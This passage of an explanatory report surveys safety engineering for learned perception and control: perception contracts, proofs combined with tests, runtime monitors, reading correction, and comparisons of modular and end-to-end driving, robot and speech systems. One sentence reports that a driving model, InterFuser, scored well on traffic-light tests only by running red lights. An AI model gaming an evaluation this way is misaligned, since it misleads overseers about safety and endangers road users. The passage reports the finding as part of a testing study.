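Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, balanced the two by also restricting the conditions of use. Their program fits a contract to sampled readings and checks whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the program divides up the starting positions, removes the lighting conditions with the worst readings, and tries again.

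They tested this on a simulated aircraft landing by camera, described by six numbers such as position and speed, and on a simulated racing drone, described by twelve. The program found a set of lighting conditions in which the aircraft would land safely from a given range of starting positions with any perception software that met the contract. Surprisingly, the set excluded some conditions with nearly normal background light, because the sun at certain angles made the runway too bright for the software to find its reference points.

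The real software did not always satisfy the contract. Its readings fell within the range in 92.4% of samples for the aircraft and 72.4% for the drone. The proof requires 100%, so it does not establish that either real system is safe. All 30 simulated landings and all 20 drone flights under the permitted conditions were safe, but 30 runs without a failure only make a failure rate above about 10% unlikely. Under the excluded conditions, 8 of 10 landings and 19 of 20 flights violated the safety requirement, so the program had excluded conditions that were dangerous.

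Fitting the contract also risks circular reasoning. The researchers need to know which positions the aircraft can reach, but this depends on the perception software, so they start from a generous overestimate. The contract also describes only the kinds of images they sampled, so different kinds of images after deployment would undermine it.

### Combining proofs with tests

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency braking system that measures the distance to the vehicle in front with radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera uses a learned model and has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings.

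When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate however wrong the camera is. If the true distance is 20 metres and both guarantees allow an error of 1 metre, the radar and laser readings lie between 19 and 21 metres. Since two of the three readings are in that range, the middle one must be too.

Engineers can therefore test only the conditions the guarantees don't cover. Suppose both guarantees apply in 80% of driving. If 300 tests spread over all conditions produce no failure, the failure rate is probably below 1%. If the engineers instead run all 300 tests in the other 20% of conditions and find no failure, the rate there is probably below 1%, so the overall rate is probably below 0.2%.

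Vin and colleagues built a tool that combines proofs, test results and manufacturers' guarantees, and tracks which evidence supports which claim. In simplified simulations of the braking system and a drone, it gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. If someone retrains the camera's model, engineers can keep the evidence about the brakes. But the result depends on the manufacturers' guarantees being true, and heavy rain might affect the radar in ways its maker did not consider.

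### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a program that checks whether a stated condition still holds while the system is running. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends such monitors because measures taken before deployment are often not enough to make learned perception safe.

A monitor usually cannot check the contract directly. To check whether a position error is under 0.5 metres, it would need the true position, and a shuttle that had the true position would not need the detector. Monitors therefore look for indirect signs of trouble.

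The condition that Păsăreanu and colleagues derived for TaxiNet can serve as a monitor that uses only the network's estimates. In the simplest version, if the aircraft starts on the line and the controller turns right, the monitor accepts only an estimate that makes the controller turn back left, and otherwise aborts the run. The researchers confirmed that the model with this monitor never breaks either safety rule.

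However, the probability of an abort approaches 100% as the run gets longer. If the chance were 1% at each step, for example, the probability of an abort within 100 steps would be 63%. A more accurate network makes the probability rise more slowly. The monitor has to be this strict because it has no access to the aircraft's true position and must allow for the worst case.

The study that replaced TaxiNet with probabilities also tested a less strict monitor, which looks for patterns inside the network that often accompany errors. The monitor rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images. The published tables show how often the network placed the aircraft's direction in the correct one of three bands.

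| | Direction right | Direction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor accepted the image | 6,935 | 2,190 |
| Monitor rejected the image | 840 | 1,143 |

The monitor caught 34% of the wrong directions, and 42% of the images it rejected had the correct direction. Not all of those rejections were false alarms, because the researchers designed the monitor to find position errors of more than 1 metre and direction errors of more than 5 degrees, which can occur even within the correct band.

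The system takes another image after each rejection and aborts after ten in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that aborts were very unlikely, but their model treats each new image as independent, which puts the chance of ten consecutive rejections at about 1 in 30 million. As with missed detections, the real chance could be much higher.

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose the shuttle's monitor catches 95% of bad frames and raises a false alarm in 1% of good ones. On an average ten-minute trip, it would catch 5.7 of the six bad frames and raise about 60 false alarms. If every alarm stopped the shuttle, the shuttle would stop about every nine seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce the number of stops but delay the response to real errors.

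### Correcting the reading instead of stopping

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a gentler response to doubt, which uses a perception contract in reverse. A second network estimates which true situations could have produced a given reading, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. For example, if the camera measures 20 metres to the car ahead, but in fog a car at 14 metres could produce the same reading, the controller acts as if the distance were 14 metres.

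They simulated a car following another in 54 scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with real perception software. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and in those 33 the car took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

Miao and colleagues prove that the correction keeps the car safe if the true situation is always among those the second network produces. This condition held for 91.2% of the data in a separate test, but they found that it had failed in the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe. Using the same perception software, the correction worked in all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one controller, in 12 with another and in only 6 with the third.

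When correction is not enough, the system needs a safe fallback. An aircraft on an empty taxiway can stop, and the TaxiNet proof counts an aborted run as safe. An aircraft about to land has to break off the approach and try again instead. A Cruise robotaxi pulled over as its fallback and, in doing so, dragged a pedestrian. A fallback therefore needs its own contract, including what it assumes about the surroundings.

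### Typed interfaces

Contracts are easier to check if the interface states what its data means. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, propose putting checkpoints, which they call "symbolic seams", between learned components and between learned and rule-based ones. Each checkpoint has three parts:

- a fixed format for the data, which can include limits on its uncertainty as well as its fields and ranges
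- a numbered version of the rules the data must satisfy
- a record of which rules the checkpoint applied and what evidence it used

Their example is an office assistant that answers questions and starts tasks. When a company adds a rule about who must approve purchases, its developers change the rules at one checkpoint and rerun its tests. Without such checkpoints, they might have to retrain a model or search for every prompt that mentions approvals.

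Schuler and colleagues have not tested the proposal experimentally, and they list as an open problem how to write a contract that allows for random variation in outputs but can still be checked. They also acknowledge that a system trained as a whole may perform better. The closest evidence is Paul and Nandy's report that fixed data types prevented most failures at boundaries between components, but that report is thinly documented. A checkpoint, like any schema, also cannot confirm that the assistant understood which purchase the user wanted.

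### Interactions that nobody wrote down

The main objection to contracts is that they protect only against interactions that someone thought to write down. Kästner and colleagues describe two blog plugins whose developers could each have written a careful contract without mentioning the other plugin's symbols.

Published proofs have similar gaps. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on controlling and verifying physical systems such as cars and robots. The papers often described their assumptions about sensing and perception too vaguely, and rarely stated those about neural networks. A guarantee applies to a real machine only if its assumptions hold there, which readers can't check when the paper doesn't state them.

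The objection is weaker when a problem shows up at an interface, because engineers then don't have to predict its cause. Suppose the household robot's planner assumes that the detector has reported the cup within the last second. A monitor can detect when this stops being true, whether the cause is the robot's arm, a cat or a power cut. The robot can then stop and ask for help instead of repeating the same movement until its battery runs out.

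Deriving a condition by computer can also reveal dangers that nobody listed, such as unsafe sequences of estimates on the taxiway. But the program searches only the model it is given. The taxiway model contains only one aircraft's position and direction, so the search cannot reveal a collision with another aircraft. Someone also has to supply the rules and the list of forbidden outcomes for the theorem on unsafe combinations.

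The objection is strongest when components can affect each other without exchanging data, as with the heater and the open window or Uber's and Volvo's radars. A contract that specifies only the messages between components would not cover either problem. Engineers have to find such effects through hazard analysis or by running the components together, and can then add them to the contracts.

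## Would training one end-to-end model remove the problem?

Contracts can miss interactions that nobody wrote down, so some developers avoid hand-written interfaces and train a single end-to-end model instead. The model takes raw sensor data and outputs the final action, such as steering. This removes some causes of interaction failure, but test results are mixed. Parts of a single network can still interfere with each other, and the model still depends on maps, controllers and people.

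### How a wrong action can correct perception

Suppose a robot's detector estimates the distance to a chair by multiplying a sensor reading by a weight w. The planner multiplies that estimate by a weight v to set the robot's speed. The reading is 10, the chair is 10 metres away, and the right speed at that distance is 5. At first w is 1.2 and v is 0.5, so the detector estimates 12 metres and the planner sets a speed of 6.

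The squared error in the speed is (10wv − 5)², or 1. Training calculates how fast this error changes with each weight:

for w: 2 × (6 − 5) × 10 × 0.5 = 10

for v: 2 × (6 − 5) × 10 × 1.2 = 24.

Both figures are positive, so lowering either weight reduces the error. If training subtracts a thousandth of each figure, w becomes 1.19, v becomes 0.476 and the speed falls to 5.66. Repeating this brings the speed close to 5, although the detector is never given the true distance. The two parts also adapt to each other at every step, which avoids the entanglement that arises when separate teams train and upgrade the models.

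A disadvantage of end-to-end training is that engineers may no longer be able to interpret the output of each part. In the same example, any two weights whose product is 0.5 give the right speed. With w = 2 and v = 0.25, the robot drives correctly, but the detector outputs 20 for the chair, which an engineer can't read as a distance. Developers can prevent this by also penalising wrong distances during training, so that only w = 1 and v = 0.5 give both the right speed and the right distance. In this hybrid design, developers train the parts together but keep some outputs readable.

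Real networks pass on long lists of numbers, and training determines what they represent. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, gives this as a reason for end-to-end training. In a post quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". Uber's rule for discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions was part of such an interface. An end-to-end model has no such rule, but it can still lose history if it receives only the last few seconds of video.

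### Driving tests in simulation

Closed-loop tests have not produced a clear winner. *ETA* (2025) reports that modular and hybrid systems did worse than end-to-end ones on a difficult public test in the driving simulator CARLA, but all the scores were extremely low. *nuCarla* (2025) reports that versions of two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, completed only 16.36% and 15.00% of routes in another CARLA test, which had 220 routes of about 20 seconds each.

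*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) tested the models in situations where safe driving was always possible. The same researchers had already tested four modular systems this way, including Baidu's Apollo. Both kinds of system caused accidents and broke traffic rules. One end-to-end model, InterFuser, passed nearly all the traffic-light tests, but a closer look showed that it was driving through red lights. MILE, another end-to-end model, had no accidents in the lane-change tests, but it could not change lanes even on an empty road. These are older models, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

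An interaction failure can also occur inside one network. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) describes a driving model with separate outputs for the planned path and the brake. The car got stuck on 42 routes. On 26 of these, the brake output held the car still while the planned path had it moving, usually at 2 to 3.5 metres per second, even though both outputs had been trained in one network. The model hit fewer vehicles than a version with a conventional controller (0.42 per route instead of 0.66), but it had also received extra training.

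### A robot model against a robot made of parts

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is the equivalent for robots. Developers start with a model that can interpret images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. One example, π0.5-DROID, was trained on 350 hours of demonstrations. It receives an instruction, images from two cameras, and the positions of the arm's joints and gripper. It outputs a series of 15 actions, each with a speed for every joint and a command to open or close the gripper. It then receives new images, so it can retry a failed grasp.

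*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared the end-to-end model with a modular system that needed no robot training data. In the modular system, separate models outline the objects, estimate distances and suggest grasps, while a version of Gemini identifies the objects and turns the instruction into a goal. A planner then computes the whole movement, and the robot carries it out without looking again.

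| Kind of task | Modular system | VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Moving one object | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| The same, among distracting objects | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Interpreting a request such as "the largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All tasks | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

The modular system's developers ran some of these trials themselves. In the 75 trials that a separate team ran, the modular system's lead was smaller, at 56% to 36%. Some members of that team are also authors of the paper.

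The VLA did better where the modular system's interfaces lost information. By default, the perception software passed on a simplified shape for each object, with any hollows filled in. The planner therefore received the wrong shape for a banana and failed in all ten simulated attempts to put one in a bin. The VLA, which works directly from images, succeeded in nine.

Training data can matter more than the choice between a modular and an end-to-end design. On a larger simulated benchmark, the modular system succeeded in 46.1% of attempts and π0.5-DROID in 13.6%. The best VLA without training data from that simulator reached 41.3%, but one trained on such data reached 60.1%. *GeoMind* (2026) found that modular robot systems also had low success rates on tasks that require spatial understanding.

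### Speech models without a transcript

A robot's speech recogniser passes on words but usually leaves out tone of voice. Some newer models process the audio directly, which should avoid that loss. Comparing them with older pipelines can mislead, because the two often use different language models. To control for this, Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, took three open speech models and paired the Whisper recogniser with the language model inside each one.

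One of these, Ultravox, classified news stories almost exactly as its matching pipeline did (κ = 0.93). When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of those shared errors the transcript was correct, so skipping the transcript could not have helped. Billa also found the words of the transcript in the models' internal calculations and showed that the models depended on them. Training had produced something like the pipeline's text interface inside the network. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, agreed less with its matching pipeline, but that did not make it more accurate.

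The three open direct models recognised emotion correctly only 30% to 44% of the time, even though this task should favour direct models. A pipeline of Whisper and the language model Qwen2.5 was right 51.8% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also takes in audio, matched that pipeline on emotion and was better at detecting sarcasm (68.1% against 60.0%).

Noise reversed one of Gemini's advantages. When judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, Gemini was 2.0 percentage points ahead of the pipeline in clear audio but 5.6 points behind when background voices were as loud as the speaker. The test used synthetic voices, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model.

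Other results also tend to favour pipelines. In *AzeroS* (2026), a language model scored 77.52 on questions given as text and 76.05 when a speech recogniser transcribed them from audio. A direct speech model from the same family scored 72.91, so skipping the transcript lowered the score about three times as much as using an imperfect one. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) notes that pipelines have consistently won recent speech translation competitions. But *Ti-Audio* (2026) reports that a direct model translated spoken Tibetan better than pipelines did, and in the EVA-Bench tests accents hurt pipelines more than direct models. A developer therefore has to compare both designs on the languages, voices and noise the robot will face.

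### Finding and repairing faults

Modular designs can make it easier to find the faulty part. In a separate set of 173 trials, Shen and colleagues traced all 55 of their robot's failures to a component. Poor grasps caused 31, wrong object shapes 13, object recognition 6, and the planner 5. They argue that tracing failures would be difficult with an end-to-end model, but they did not measure how difficult.

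Some end-to-end driving models explain their actions in words, but an explanation helps engineers find a fault only if it reflects what the model computed. *Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen et al., 2025) points out that most earlier work did not tie explanations to the model's intermediate outputs. Engineers can also examine the network directly, and Teslarati reports that Tesla has built tools to interpret and test its own network.

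Joint training can also damage a part that already works well. *FROST-Drive* (2026) used the image-processing part of a vision-language model in an end-to-end driving model, which predicted paths better when training left that part unchanged. The paper attributes this partly to the general knowledge the part had already learned. Training an early stage to reduce errors in the final action can therefore make that stage worse, especially if the driving data is much narrower than the data it originally learned from.

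Schuler and colleagues argue that a small change to an end-to-end model requires broad retesting, because perception and decision-making share the same weights. They offer no measurements, but there is evidence that a targeted repair can work. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) retrained two driving models on simulated dangerous scenes chosen to target each model's weaknesses. Collision rates in closed-loop tests fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for one model and from 37.5% to 19.2% for the other, while normal driving stayed largely the same.

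Retraining on dangerous scenes that the researchers had not chosen for either model worked less well. It cut the first model's collision rate to 19.1% but raised the second's slightly, to 38.8%. The developers could discover this only by testing each retrained model as a whole.

### Hybrid designs

Several companies now combine joint training with readable outputs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with three main parts. The first quickly combines camera, laser and radar data. The second, a slower vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle in the road. The third uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. Training adjusts all three parts to reduce errors in the result.

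The parts exchange learned lists of numbers, but they also describe objects and road layouts in a form people can read. Engineers can therefore check whether the first part found every object in a scene, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains. A separate program checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

Waymo has moved towards this design after finding problems with both modular and purely end-to-end systems. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the company's early collection of specialised models "modular spaghetti" that became impossible to maintain at scale. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. He gave no test results,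 and Axios notes that the standards Waymo favours suit a company with a long head start.

An end-to-end model can produce readable outputs without driving worse. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026), adding object detection to two end-to-end models raised their driving scores slightly, from 46.3 to 47.7 and from 32.2 to 33.5, though the test was not closed-loop.

General Motors and Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, both use the name "compound AI", but for different designs. According to *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), GM trains the parts together, keeps readable outputs and checks the final path. Mobileye says it develops perception, planning and control independently.

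Tesla and Wayve, a British company, describe the most unified systems. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, agreed on a Sequoia Capital podcast that his system is essentially one huge network between the sensors and the car's motion. But Understanding AI points out that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system".

NVIDIA runs two driving programs side by side in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, one end-to-end and one conventional. Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) reports that each program proposes a path and another component chooses between them. Each program provides a check on the other, but someone has to write the rule for when they disagree, a problem Uber avoided by switching off Volvo's emergency braking.

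A hybrid's parts can disagree even after joint training. *Senna-2* (2026) therefore measures how often a vision-language model's decision matches the driving model's planned path. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a robot arm performed better when its system chose a readable series of steps before moving. The robot put away an unfamiliar sponge in 65% of attempts, compared with 55% for the baseline, and an unfamiliar towel in 55%, compared with 30%.

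### What stays separate

Even an end-to-end model depends on components that others built. Tesla's network uses data from navigation maps, and Waymo's cars use detailed maps that the company keeps updating. A road may have changed since the last update, so the model has to learn when to rely on the camera instead of the map.

A VLA's output also has to reach the motors. π0.5-DROID outputs joint speeds, and other software has to make the arm follow them. Shen and colleagues had to write a new controller for their modular robot because existing controllers did not follow the robot's planned movements closely enough. Errors of less than a centimetre could make the robot miss an object.

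One company's end-to-end model can become a component in another's system. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) describes a version of the open-source driving software Autoware that uses NVIDIA's Alpamayo model. Alpamayo processes the camera images and produces a path in the format Autoware requires. Each time NVIDIA releases a new version of Alpamayo, Autoware's developers have to check whether the rest of their software still works with it. NVIDIA also compresses its 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo model to about 2 billion parameters for use in cars, so tests of the large model are not enough to show how the small one will drive.

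People remain part of the system too. The Waymo in Austin had already stopped for the school bus when a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus was not loading. In the San Francisco blackout, the cars needed more answers than the remote staff could give. Replacing all the software in each car with one network would not have corrected the worker's answer or shortened the queue of requests.
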